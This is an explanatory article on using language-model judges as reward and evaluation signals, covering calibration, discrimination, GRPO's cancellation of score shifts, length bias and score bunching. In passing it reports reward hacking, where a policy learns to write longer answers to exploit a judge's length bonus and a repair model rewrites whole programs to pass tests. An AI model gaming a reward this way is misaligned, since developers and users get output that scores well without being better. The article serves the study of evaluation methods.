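# Scoring with a language-model judge when no verifiable reward exists: calibration, verbosity bias and trust

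## What is a language-model judge, and what does it mean for its scores to be calibrated?

A language-model judge is a language model that scores or compares text, usually answers written by another language model. Developers use judges when no program can check whether an output is good. The judge reads the request and the answer, then returns a verdict, often a number from 1 to 10. A judge may be miscalibrated, meaning that its scores don't match the ones human readers would give. For example, it may give an 8 to answers that people would give a 5.

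When a model is asked for the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100, a few lines of code can compare its answer with 5,050. The check takes almost no compute and gives the same result every time. If the task is instead a 500-word story about a lighthouse keeper who fears the dark, code can count the words and search for "lighthouse", but it cannot compute whether the story is good, because there is no stored answer to compare it with and two excellent stories might not share a sentence.

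The sum has a verifiable reward, which is a score that a program can compute by comparing an output with a known answer or by running it through a test suite or proof checker. The term "reward" comes from reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes high-scoring outputs more likely. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the phrase "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", gives a fixed reward α if the answer is verifiably correct and 0 otherwise. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) points out that for criteria such as aesthetics or creativity, the reward has to come from human feedback, a model of human preferences, or a language model's annotations.

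Many tasks are only partly verifiable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, cautions that even where a checker exists, it usually captures only a narrow part of quality. For example, the program that accepts 5,050 gives the same reward to a clear explanation and a muddled one.

### How a judge gives its verdict

In single-answer scoring, the judge sees one answer and gives it a number. (Papers often call this "pointwise" scoring.) In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers and picks the better one or calls a tie. A prompt for single-answer scoring, invented here for the lighthouse story, might read:

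> Below are a request and a short story written in response. Rate the story from 1 to 10 as a demanding reader of fiction would. A 1 is unreadable; a 10 could go into a good magazine unchanged. Give your reasons in two sentences, then the score on its own line.
>
> Request: [request]
> Story: [story]

The prompt describes the two ends of the scale and leaves open what a 6 is, which is typical.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes a trade-off between pairwise comparison and single-answer scoring. Pairwise comparison becomes impractical with many answers because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of answers. Ten answers make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. Single-answer scoring needs only one call per answer, but it can miss small differences between two answers, and its scores are likely to shift more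 when the judge model changes. Where a correct solution exists, the judge can also receive it as a reference, which helps with maths.

People use the resulting scores to measure a system, to choose the best of several answers, and to train a model. Zheng and colleagues measured a chatbot by having GPT-4 score its replies to 80 two-part questions from 1 to 10, and reported the average of the 160 scores. Choosing the best of several answers is called best-of-N selection. For example, a model might write eight drafts, and the user sees the one the judge scores highest. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) names this as a setting where ratings of single answers matter. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues used scores for training. They had a policy (the model in training) write eight answers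 to each instruction. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 9, and the training step made the answers that scored above their group's average more likely.

A language-model judge can choose among drafts as long as it gives the best one the highest score. But for a report that a chatbot averages 7.5 out of 10 to be informative, readers need to know what level of quality a 7.5 represents.

### Calibration and discrimination

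A judge is calibrated if, for every score s on the scale,

E[human score | judge score = s] = s.

A judge is calibrated at 8 if the answers it scores 8 also average 8 when people score them. People may still give individual answers a 6 or a 10. If their average is 5.5, the judge is two and a half points too generous at that score, and it may be more or less generous at other scores.

Whether a judge is calibrated depends on whose scores it is compared with. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 models with human annotators and found that, on graded ratings, all the models tracked non-experts more closely than experts. A judge that matches crowd workers' scores for a medical answer may therefore give a very different score from a doctor's.

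Discrimination is the probability that the judge gives the better of two answers the higher score. It depends only on the order of the scores, so adding 3 to every score from a calibrated judge would not change its discrimination, but the scores would no longer be calibrated.

Take five answers and two invented judges.

| Answer | People's score | Lenient judge | Scrambled judge |
|---|---|---|---|
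| A | 2 | 7.0 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 7.5 | 8 |
| C | 5 | 8.0 | 5 |
| D | 6 | 8.5 | 2 |
| E | 8 | 9.0 | 6 |
| Average | 5 | 8.0 | 5 |

The lenient judge puts all ten pairs in the right order, so its discrimination is 1. Its scores are much too high, and they span only two points when quality spans six. Real judges often bunch their scores similarly.

The scrambled judge has exactly the right average. It even uses the same five numbers as the people do, on the wrong answers. It orders five pairs of ten correctly, which is what a coin would manage. Nor is it calibrated: people gave a 6 to the answer it scored 2, and a 4 to the answer it scored 8. (With five answers each score occurs once, so the conditional average is a single number. A real check needs many answers at each score.)

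By average error, the scrambled judge looks better. Its scores miss people's by 2.4 points on average and the lenient judge's by 3. A decomposition from the study of forecasts explains why this is misleading. Dimitriadis and Puke (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, split a forecast's average error into parts:

error = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

Uncertainty is how much the outcomes vary. Miscalibration is the error removed by fitting a straight line from forecasts to outcomes. Discrimination, here an amount of error and not a probability, is how much lower the error of the corrected forecasts is than that of a constant guess. With squared error, miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty is 10.62 − 3.92 + 4 = 10.7 for the lenient judge in the table and 4 − 0 + 4 = 8 for the scrambled one. Fitting the best line removes almost all of the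 lenient judge's error, turning its scores into 2.2, 3.6, 5.0, 6.4 and 7.8, each within 0.4 of the human score. The best line for the scrambled judge gives every answer a 5.

A judge that gives every one of these answers a 5 is perfectly calibrated on them, because people's ratings of them also average 5, but it can't help choose between drafts because it scores them all the same.

### Agreement, correlation and kappa

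Papers that test judges seldom report calibration in this sense. They mostly report one of three other measures.

Exact agreement is the share of items on which the judge and a person give the same verdict. It suits pairwise comparisons but can mislead on a ten-point scale. For example, the lenient judge agrees with people on none of the five answers, while the scrambled judge agrees on one.

Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the paired scores follow a straight line. Spearman's ρ first replaces each score with its rank, so only order counts. The lenient judge has a Pearson correlation of 0.99 with people and a ρ of 1, and the scrambled judge scores 0 on both. Kendall's τ, also common, is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number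 of pairs. Without ties, it equals twice the discrimination minus one. All three measures are higher when the judge orders answers as people do, and a constant error in level does not affect them.

Cohen's kappa corrects exact agreement for luck. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, give the standard formula:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement to expect by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level.

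Suppose a person reads 100 answers and accepts 80 of them, while a judge accepts 90. They both accept 75 and both reject 5, so they agree on 80%. If each had judged at random in those proportions, both would accept an answer with probability 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72 and both would reject it with probability 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02. Chance agreement is therefore 0.74, and kappa is κ = (0.80 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) ≈ 0.23. A judge that accepted all 100 answers without reading them would also agree with the person 80% of the time, but its kappa would be 0.

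This basic form of kappa treats a 7 against an 8 as the same size of disagreement as a 1 against an 8, so it suits categories better than numerical scores. Bavaresco and colleagues accordingly used kappa for categorical labels and Spearman's correlation for graded ones.

### Right order, wrong level

In real data too, correcting a judge's scores can bring them closer to human scores without improving how well they rank the answers. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, tested 17 methods for bringing judge scores into line with human scores, using four judge models and five datasets. Fourteen of the methods improved significantly on the raw scores, but the median Spearman correlation with human scores was 0.494 both before and after correction. Many of the methods cannot reorder the answers because they never reverse two scores, but the correlation held for the others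 as well.

*A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) provides a smaller example. Decompilers reconstruct source code from a compiled program, and a language model can then tidy the result. A judge and a human rater both scored the code before and after tidying. Their rankings were similar (ρ = 0.77), but the judge's scores showed an improvement 2.8 times as large as the human's. One rater and 20 pairs of programs are too few to tell which of the two was wrong. Reporting only the correlation would have hidden their disagreement about how much the tidying helped.

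A model can discriminate better than another and still be worse calibrated. Dimitriadis and Puke examined forecasts of daily stock-market variance. A model that used intraday prices separated calm days from turbulent ones better than a standard model did and had a lower average error, but it failed a calibration test that the standard model passed.

The absolute level of scores matters most when comparing them across judges. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026) found that different judge models produced different score distributions for the same kind of conversation, with Qwen2.5 consistently scoring lower than human raters did. When one judge replaces another, their average scores are therefore on different scales. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) also distinguish ranking systems from reporting their absolute level. They warn that the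 ranking can also be wrong if a judge overrates one system's style more than another's.

### A different meaning of "calibration"

Machine-learning papers often use "calibration" to describe a model's confidence in its own answers. In this sense, a model is calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026), in *Hierarchies of Calibration*, call this confidence calibration and note that the various notions of calibration have gone by "a perplexing variety of names".

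A judge can have both properties or only one. When it assigns a probability of 0.8 to answer A beating answer B, we can check whether it is right in 80% of such cases. That check doesn't show whether a person would also give 8 out of 10 to an answer the judge scores 8.

*To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports on both pairwise verdicts and scores for single answers. For the model Kev-4B, the typical gap between its confidence in a pairwise verdict and its actual accuracy was 0.058, about the same as the 0.056 for Anthropic's Haiku. Its scores for single answers were clearly worse than Haiku's. They correlated with people's helpfulness ratings at about 0.32 (Spearman), against 0.43 or 0.44 for Haiku and the other generative judges. From here on, "calibration" alone means calibration of scores.

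### Where the method came from

Two papers from 2023 made judging with a language model a standard method. One, by Zheng and colleagues, named it "LLM-as-a-judge". They wanted to rank chatbots by how much people liked them, but multiple-choice tests did not capture this, and human votes were slow and expensive to collect. To check the judges, they collected about 3,000 votes from 58 labellers, mostly graduate students, on a set of questions they released as MT-Bench. GPT-4 agreed with the labellers about as often as the labellers agreed with one another.

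In *G-EVAL*, Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to score summaries and dialogue. They gave it a task and a criterion such as coherence, had it write its own evaluation steps, and then asked for a score, from 1 to 5 for summaries. Established automatic measures such as ROUGE count the words that an output shares with a reference text, so someone has to write a reference for every item. GPT-4 used no reference, and on a set of news summaries its scores had an average Spearman correlation of 0.514 with human ratings, compared with 0.205 for the best ROUGE variant.

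In 2026 Norman and colleagues called language-model judging the dominant way to evaluate language models. Training added to the demand for judges, because verifiable rewards had produced large gains in maths and programming and developers wanted similar gains in writing, which has no standard solutions to check against (*StoryAlign*, 2026). *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reports that optimising a writing model without a verifier tends to produce fluent but low-quality text, now widely known as "AI slop". *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026) notes that training on open-ended tasks often relies on a judge with a written list of criteria, and that ordinary reinforcement learning uses only the judge's final score and discards its comments.

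## Why use a judge whose scores are not calibrated?

Developers use uncalibrated judges because checkers and human readers cover too little of the work, and because several common uses of a score depend only on which answer scores higher. The case rests on four premises:

1. Many valuable tasks have no program that can check the result.
2. Human labels for those tasks are slow, expensive and noisy.
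3. Training a model only on what a program can check neglects the rest of what people want.
4. Choosing among answers, and some kinds of training, need the order of the answers and not the level of their scores.

If these premises hold, a judge that orders answers better than the available substitutes is worth using for choosing between answers and for training, even if it gives an 8 to answers that deserve a 5. Developers also commonly use raw judge scores as pass marks and publish them as results, but this argument doesn't cover those uses.

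### What checkers and people leave uncovered

No program can check whether the lighthouse story is good. People can judge it, but RAND, an American research institute, identifies the high cost and slow speed of expert grading as the constraint on evaluating language models at scale. (It also lists bias and poor agreement with experts among the faults of existing judges.) Training needs far more labels than evaluation does. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) needed 600,000 pairwise comparisons to prepare training data from 60,000 instructions. At a minute each, these would take one person 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work. In reinforcement learning, the policy also keeps generating new answers, which nobody could have labelled in advance.

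Human labels aren't a clean standard either, as the labellers in the study by Zheng and colleagues also disagreed with one another.

A developer could instead train only on the parts of a task that a program can check. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can have a drawback. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model to fix faulty Python programs, with a reward of 1 if the fix passed every test. The prompt told the model not to rewrite everything from scratch, but it learned to do so because a rewrite that passes gets the same reward as a one-line repair. Programmers usually prefer the small repair because they can see what changed. When the researchers multiplied the test reward by a second reward for resembling human fixes, the edits stayed small and accuracy still rose from 50% to 65%.

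The second reward came from a model trained on human-written fixes, not from a prompted judge, so the experiment supports the claim that tests leave something out but doesn't show that a judge would supply it. A judge's verdict can also be too narrow a target. In the same study's story-writing experiment, a judge provided the reward by comparing each story with a human one. The policy trained on that reward alone won more comparisons, but its stories became less varied and less like human stories.

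### Choosing the best answer needs only the order

Let g be any strictly increasing function, such as one that adds 3, halves every score or compresses the top of the scale. The answer with the highest score r also has the highest g(r), so best-of-N selection shows the user the same answer whether it uses r or g(r). The lenient judge in the five-answer table picks E, as people would.

The benefit of choosing the draft with the highest judge score depends on discrimination, the judge's ability to rank better drafts above worse ones. Suppose a model writes two drafts whose human scores differ by two points, and the judge picks the better one 65% of the time. The chosen draft then scores on average 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.3 points higher than one chosen at random. Recalibrating the judge without changing its ranking does not change this gain. Ties do reduce the benefit. If the judge gives five of eight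 drafts an 8 and the others lower scores, the choice among those five is random.

### GRPO cancels shift and scale

Reinforcement learning looks like a harder case, because the training program uses the scores themselves and not just the winner. But one widely used method removes their level before using them. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of answers and a reward model or judge scores each one. The program then converts each score rᵢ into an "advantage":

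Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r),

where mean(r) and std(r) are the average and standard deviation of the group's scores. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Earlier methods trained a second network to predict how much reward to expect; GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves memory and computation.

Now replace every score r by a·r + b, with a above 0. The average becomes a·mean(r) + b. The standard deviation becomes a·std(r), because adding b moves all the scores together without spreading them. The new advantage is

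(a·rᵢ + b − a·mean(r) − b) / (a·std(r)) = a·(rᵢ − mean(r)) / (a·std(r)) = Aᵢ.

Both a and b drop out. For example, a judge that gives four answers 7.5, 8, 8 and 8.5 produces the advantages −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. A judge that gives them 2, 5, 5 and 8 produces the same four numbers, because its scores are six times the other judge's minus 43. (These figures divide by the number of answers when computing the standard deviation; some programs divide by one fewer, which shrinks all the advantages equally.)

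The values of a and b can also differ from prompt to prompt. A judge that scores poems too high and essays too low does no harm here, because GRPO only compares responses to the same prompt.

Applied to the five answers from the earlier table, the formula gives:

| Answer | Advantage from people's scores | From the lenient judge | From the scrambled judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.5 | −1.41 | −0.5 |
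| B | −0.5 | −0.71 | 1.5 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.71 | −1.5 |
| E | 1.5 | 1.41 | 0.5 |

The lenient judge would train the policy almost as people's own scores would. The scrambled judge, which had the lower average error, would push the policy hardest towards B, an answer that people scored 4.

The lenient judge's advantages differ slightly from people's because its scores are not an exact linear function of theirs. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that centring and standardising remove only linear changes in reward. GRPO is therefore sensitive to more kinds of score distortion than best-of-N selection, which is unaffected by any change that preserves the order of the scores. Suppose people would score four answers 2, 5, 5 and 8, and a judge that compresses high scores gives them 8, 9, 9 and 9. The advantages become −1.73, 0.58, 0.58 and 0.58, so the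 policy learns to avoid the worst answer but not to prefer the best one to the middle two.

### Errors that do not cancel

The b in the derivation must be the same for every answer in the group, but a bonus for length or style varies with the answer. If the judge that gives 7.5, 8, 8 and 8.5 adds one point to the first answer for being long, the scores become 8.5, 8, 8 and 8.5. The advantages are then 1, −1, −1 and 1, so training reinforces the worst answer as strongly as the best.

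If a judge spreads the same answers over 2, 5, 5 and 8, a one-point length bonus for the worst answer has much less effect. The advantages become −1.26, −0.14, −0.14 and 1.54, so the worst answer still ranks last. Score compression is harmless in GRPO if the length bonus and the quality differences shrink by the same factor, but the bonus gains influence if it stays the same size while the quality differences shrink.

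Ties are also a problem. If all four answers score 8, the scores have no spread and every advantage is 0 (programs usually add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero). The policy learns nothing from that group, even if one answer was plainly better.

Suppose next that the same four answers would normally all get an 8, but the judge happens to give one a 9. That answer gets an advantage of 1.73, and the others get −0.58 each. The advantages would be the same if the 9 were an 8.01, because dividing by the standard deviation gives a trivial difference as much influence as a large one.

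Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, split each score into true quality plus random noise. The variance of a group's scores is then roughly the variance of quality plus the variance of the noise, and GRPO rescales this total to 1 for every prompt by dividing by the group's standard deviation. If the answers' true quality has a standard deviation of 0.2 points and the judge's noise has one of 0.6, noise accounts for 0.36 of the total variance of 0.40, or 90%. The division gives this group the same influence as one whose quality has a standard deviation of 2 points, with the same noise. Without it, typical advantages would be about 0.63 in the first group and 2.09 in the second, so the first would have less than a third of the second's influence.

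Li and colleagues tested this on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Removing the division raised its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, from 48.7% to 52.6%, and its win rate on the creative-writing prompts of another test, Arena-Hard, from 61.1% to 68.1%. The reward came from a trained reward model, not a prompted judge, but it was similarly fine-grained and noisy. On maths problems with exact rewards of 0 or 1, the division made little difference. The drawback of removing it is that the scale a no longer cancels, so prompts on which the judge spreads its scores widely count for more.

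Dividing by the group's standard deviation does not always hurt. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a study of models that recommend items, works out an extreme case in which the reward is the share of 40 people who named an item. With the division, a hit on an item that one person named can receive the same advantage as a hit on an item that all 40 named. The paper presents this as a worst case, and the division still improved its 2-billion-parameter model.

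A chance error in one score also changes the advantages of answers that the judge scored consistently. In the example above, three answers kept their 8s while their advantages moved from 0 to −0.58. In *SetGRPO*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) had the same judge score the same groups of answers twice. The changes in advantage were correlated across each group, and the two sets of scores could even produce updates in opposing directions. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) finds that judge noise can turn a positive advantage negative when the noise is about as large as the answer's true distance from the group average.

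Random errors in the judge's scores mostly slow training down, because they average out over many groups. A length bonus consistently favors longer answers, so a policy can learn to raise its scores by writing more, which is a form of reward hacking.

### Uses that do need calibration

Suppose a developer wants to keep only answers worth at least 7 out of 10. The lenient judge passes all five answers in the earlier table, while people would pass only E. The pass mark fails even though the judge puts the answers in the right order. A developer who wants the best fifth of the answers can select by rank instead, and the lenient judge then selects E. But selecting by rank always keeps a fifth of the answers, even when every answer is bad.

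An uncalibrated judge can mislead when scores are compared across prompts. If it adds a point to poems and takes one from essays, a chatbot that is equally weak at both will seem to need more practice with essays. GRPO cancels these offsets within each prompt, but they remain when average scores are compared between tasks. Adding a point to every score would not cause this problem, because the weaker task would still score lower.

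| Use | What the scores must get right | Needs calibration? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the best of several drafts | The top answer to one prompt | No |
| Picking a good and a bad answer as a training pair | The two extremes for one prompt | No |
| GRPO | Order and relative gaps within a group | No |
| Ranking systems on the same prompts with one judge | Average differences between systems | Not if the judge's error is the same for every system |
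| Finding a model's weakest tasks | Differences between prompts | Yes, or at least the same error on every prompt |
| Applying a pass mark | The level at the mark | Yes, near the mark |
| Reporting quality as a number | The level across the scale | Yes |

Small changes to the judging procedure can also shift the absolute scores. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, asked judges to rate answers on five criteria, either all at once or one at a time. The absolute scores changed dramatically, but the ranking of the models barely changed. So if a chatbot scored 7.5 last year and 8.1 today, it may have improved, or its developer may have changed the judge's instructions.

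Some training also depends on the exact size of a reward. *AlphaBet* (2026) trained a model to give probabilities for future events, using scoring rules that give the highest expected reward when the model reports its honest probability. GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards distorted that incentive. The model became overconfident and its probabilities became less accurate, although the outcome it rated most likely was right about as often as before. No judge was involved, so this division can remove information carried by the size of a reward even when the reward is computed perfectly.

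### Imperfect judges in training

Two studies trained models on the verdicts of uncalibrated judges. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on medical and scientific questions. Qwen wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model, scored them.

As a baseline, the judge saw only the prompt and the answer and gave a score from 1 (very poor) to 10 (excellent). For a second baseline, it also saw a reference answer. In the paper's main method, it saw a list of criteria written for that particular question, such as whether the answer recommended a safe dose, and again gave one score from 1 to 10. A stronger language model had written the criteria with the reference answer in view. (The program converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 1, which by the derivation above makes no difference to GRPO.)

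For one comparison, the researchers trained on 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a collection of clinical conversations with criteria written by doctors, and tested on 1,000 others:

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge sees only the answer | 23.9% |
| Judge also sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Judge sees generated criteria, made without references | 32.0% |
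| Judge sees generated criteria, made with references | 35.9% |
| Judge sees criteria written by people | 34.8% |

Even a judge given only a 1-to-10 scale produced a better model than imitating the experts' answers did, though only by 3.5 points. Most of the further gain came from telling the judge what a good answer to each question contains. Neither improvement required calibrating the judge's scores to human scores.

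The advantage of criteria over a bare score depended on the judge. In a separate comparison on medical data, it was 4.7 points with the smallest judge, Qwen-7B (26.7% against 22.0%), 2.6 with GPT-4o-mini, and only 0.1 with Qwen-14B. A language model also graded the HealthBench answers, which could favour a policy trained to satisfy such a grader. The gains on GPQA-Diamond are less exposed to this problem because it consists of hard multiple-choice science questions with known answers. On that test, the model trained with criteria did up to 7% better, in relative terms, than the one trained with a bare score.

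Shi and colleagues let a model judge its own answers. They first trained two small models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, to imitate reference answers from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3, which cost about $40 for all 60,000 instructions. Each small model then wrote five new answers per instruction, compared all ten pairs itself, and kept the answers with the best and worst records. A second round of training, direct preference optimisation (DPO), made the best answer more likely relative to the worst. DPO used only the judge's choice of best and worst, so the training never used an absolute score.

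Before this training, the Llama judge had disagreed with people on more than a quarter of the pairs in five test sets when it had no reference answer. The next table shows the results on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, where another judge compares a model's answers with GPT-4's.

| Training | Llama, AlpacaEval | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 25.0 | 27.1 | 14.4 | 23.4 |
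| Imitating references | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| Then DPO, pairs chosen by word overlap with the reference | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
| Then DPO, self-judge without reference | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| Then DPO, self-judge with reference | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
| Then DPO, trained reward model | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

Without a reference, the self-judge improved scores by 11.6 to 16.3 points over imitation alone. With a reference, it did about as well as a reward model that other researchers had trained for the purpose. Scoring by word overlap with the reference helped much less on AlpacaEval, but on Arena-Hard with Llama it came within two points of the self-judge without a reference, a difference within the margin of error.

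Showing the Llama self-judge weaker references from GPT-4o-mini added 16.6 points on Arena-Hard but only 1.8 on AlpacaEval. References helped most with coding and maths, the tasks that come closest to having verifiable answers. They helped Qwen less on creative tasks.

Language-model judges scored both tests, so part of each gain may come from learning to write answers that such judges score highly. But the judges were different models from the one that chose the training pairs, and AlpacaEval corrects for length. The results are good evidence that an uncalibrated judge can improve the scores a model gets from another judge, and weaker evidence that people would prefer the model's answers.

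### The case for no score at all

Some critics argue that a score nobody has validated is worse than no score, because it looks like a measurement. *Which LLM-as-a-Judge Should I (Not) Adopt?* makes this objection to "circular" judges, which share the blind spots of the system they grade. Such a judge confidently gives high scores, and a company that trusts them may release an inferior product. The piece argues that a flawed judge gives "a false sense of security" and so is not better than having none.

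*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a position paper, argues that people have adopted language-model judges faster than they have examined them. It questions four assumptions: that judges can stand in for human judgement, that they are capable evaluators, that they scale, and that they are cheap. The paper draws on measurement theory from the social sciences, where researchers have long had to quantify concepts such as democracy. In that tradition, a number is a valid measurement only if it can be interpreted in terms of the concept it is meant to capture. A helpfulness score of 7.5 would therefore need a definition of helpfulness and evidence that the score follows it.

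Feuer and colleagues provide evidence that judge-based rankings can also look more reliable than they are. They had four judges compare answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then give an overall verdict. On average, the ratings on the five criteria left about 55% of the variation in the overall verdicts unexplained. For one judge, DeepSeek-R1-32B without its reasoning mode, the figure was around 90%. Yet when the researchers converted the verdicts into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players, the ranking looked almost perfectly stable. Unexplained variation isn't necessarily noise, since a judge may respond to a real quality that the five criteria miss, but readers can't see it in the final ranking.

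Developers who refuse to score answers still have to choose between them. One with eight drafts has to show the user one, and one training a model has to reward something. They could choose by chance, word overlap or whatever a program can check, but each of these has its own errors. Shi and colleagues' self-judge was completely circular, yet it chose better training pairs than word overlap did, at least as other judges measured the result. They never presented its verdicts as a measure of how good the answers were.

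The objection is much stronger when people do read the number that way. If a team skips the fifty answers it would have read before a release because a dashboard shows 8.4, the judge has left the team worse off. *LLJ Cards* (2026) tries to prevent this without giving up judges, by offering guiding questions that lead users to apply them in a more valid and reliable way. The team could also let the judge choose among drafts, leave the 8.4 off the dashboard and read the fifty answers.

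## Why do scores from 1 to 10 bunch near the top and change from run to run?

Scores change between runs mainly because a language model chooses its words partly at random, and experiments support that explanation well. The bunching is harder to explain, and researchers have proposed several causes but tested only some of them. Scores also don't bunch near the top for every judge, since many language-model judges mark student essays lower than people do.

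### Twelve judges, ten runs each

*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* measured both problems. It used 5,000 prompts from a public training set that gives each prompt a preferred and a rejected answer. Twelve judges scored each answer alone, with no reference answer. Nine were general-purpose open models, and the other three were trained specifically as judges. The judging prompt described every score on the scale in a sentence or two and told the judge to write feedback before giving its score.

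The judges used a scale of 1 to 5 and one of 1 to 10, and gave each answer ten scores. The temperature was 0.7. (Temperature is the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words; at 0 it always takes the likeliest one.)

To measure stability, the researchers counted how often a judge's score matched its own most frequent score for the same answer. The rate was 70–80% for the steadiest judges, Qwen2.5 70B and Selene 70B, and 40–50% for Llama 8B and Prometheus 7B. If a judge gives an answer an 8 in 70% of runs and a 7 in the rest, two runs agree only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²).

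Preferred answers often averaged above 8 out of 10, but Qwen2.5 70B and Selene gave even rejected answers averages between 7 and 8. When the gap between good and bad answers is this small, a one-point change from run to run can reverse their order.

Many pairs tied. For Llama 70B on the five-point scale, the paper reports that the preferred answer scored strictly higher in 50.1% of pairs and at least as high in 92.6%, so the two answers tied in 42.5%. The rejected answer scored higher in the remaining 7.4%.

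| Judge | Scale | Preferred answer higher | Tie | Rejected answer higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 1–5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama 70B | 1–10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| Selene 70B | 1–5 | 50.0% | 43.8% | 6.2% |
| Selene 70B | 1–10 | 56.4% | 34.0% | 9.6% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

The finer scale reduced ties but also produced more wrong orderings. For Llama 70B, ties fell by 15.4 points, of which 11.1 became correct orderings and 4.3 became wrong ones. For InternLM, ties fell by 35.2 points, split almost evenly between correct and wrong orderings, as random guessing would produce.

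If a developer must pick one answer and breaks ties by tossing a coin, Llama 70B picks the preferred answer 71.4% of the time on the five-point scale and 74.8% on the ten-point scale. For nine of the 12 judges, this rate changed by less than one percentage point in either direction. The ten-point scale helped the better judges a little, but for most of the others it replaced ties with guesses.

These results have two limitations. GPT-4 supplied the preferences, so a "correct" ordering is one that matches GPT-4's, which people might not share. The ten-point prompt, as printed in the paper, describes ten scores but specifies "an integer between 1 and 5". The averages above 8 show that judges often gave scores above 5 anyway, but the instruction may have affected how they used the scale.

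### When is a narrow band of high scores a mistake?

The experiment had no human scores for these answers, so it can't show that a 7 was too high for the rejected ones. People also score chatbot answers above the middle of the scale. The same paper lists the average human rating on FLASK, a set of 2,001 rated answers, as 3.81 out of 5, equivalent to about 7.3 on a scale from 1 to 10.

A narrow spread can be correct too. Let H be the human score and J the judge's score. If the judge is calibrated, E[H | J] = J, and it follows that the covariance of H and J equals the variance of J. Dividing by both standard deviations gives

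correlation(H, J) = sd(J) / sd(H).

A calibrated judge whose scores correlate with people's at 0.5 therefore spreads them half as widely as people do. A judge that can barely tell the answers apart should stay close to the average. The lenient judge in the earlier five-answer table has a correlation of 0.99, so calibration doesn't explain its narrow spread.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared how widely judges and human raters spread their scores on writing traits such as grammar and cohesion. Individual raters gave a 4 or 5 in 25.4% of their ratings, while none of five related judges did so in more than 9.3% of its scores for any trait. The paper concludes that these judges compressed the scale more than a single rater's noise would explain. By the equation above, some of that compression could still be reasonable caution, but a judge that hardly ever gives a 4 or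 5 can't pick out the best writing.

### Judges that bunch elsewhere

These writing judges avoided the top of the scale. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026), a study of clinical scoring, also examines how scores cluster towards the middle. It warns that errors at the extremes matter most when a score determines who needs further screening.

Models can also use the same scale differently when scoring the same material. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), judges scored attempted solutions to research-level maths problems from 1 to 10. Two Qwen3 models gave scores heavily concentrated near 10, while OpenAI's open models GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B used much more of the scale.

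*When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) asked judges whether a passage was relevant to a search query. The judges rated passages too high far more often than too low. On a graded scale, they often called irrelevant passages marginally or moderately relevant, but seldom gave them the top mark.

Judges can also score too low. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 judges mark 977 Portuguese practice essays on the 0–1,000 scale of Brazil's university entrance exam. Eleven were harsher than the human markers on average. The average differences ranged from 30 points above the human marks for Llama 3.3 70B to 189 below for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Yet all 12 judges' correlations with the human marks were between 0.47 and 0.56, since a constant offset doesn't affect correlation.

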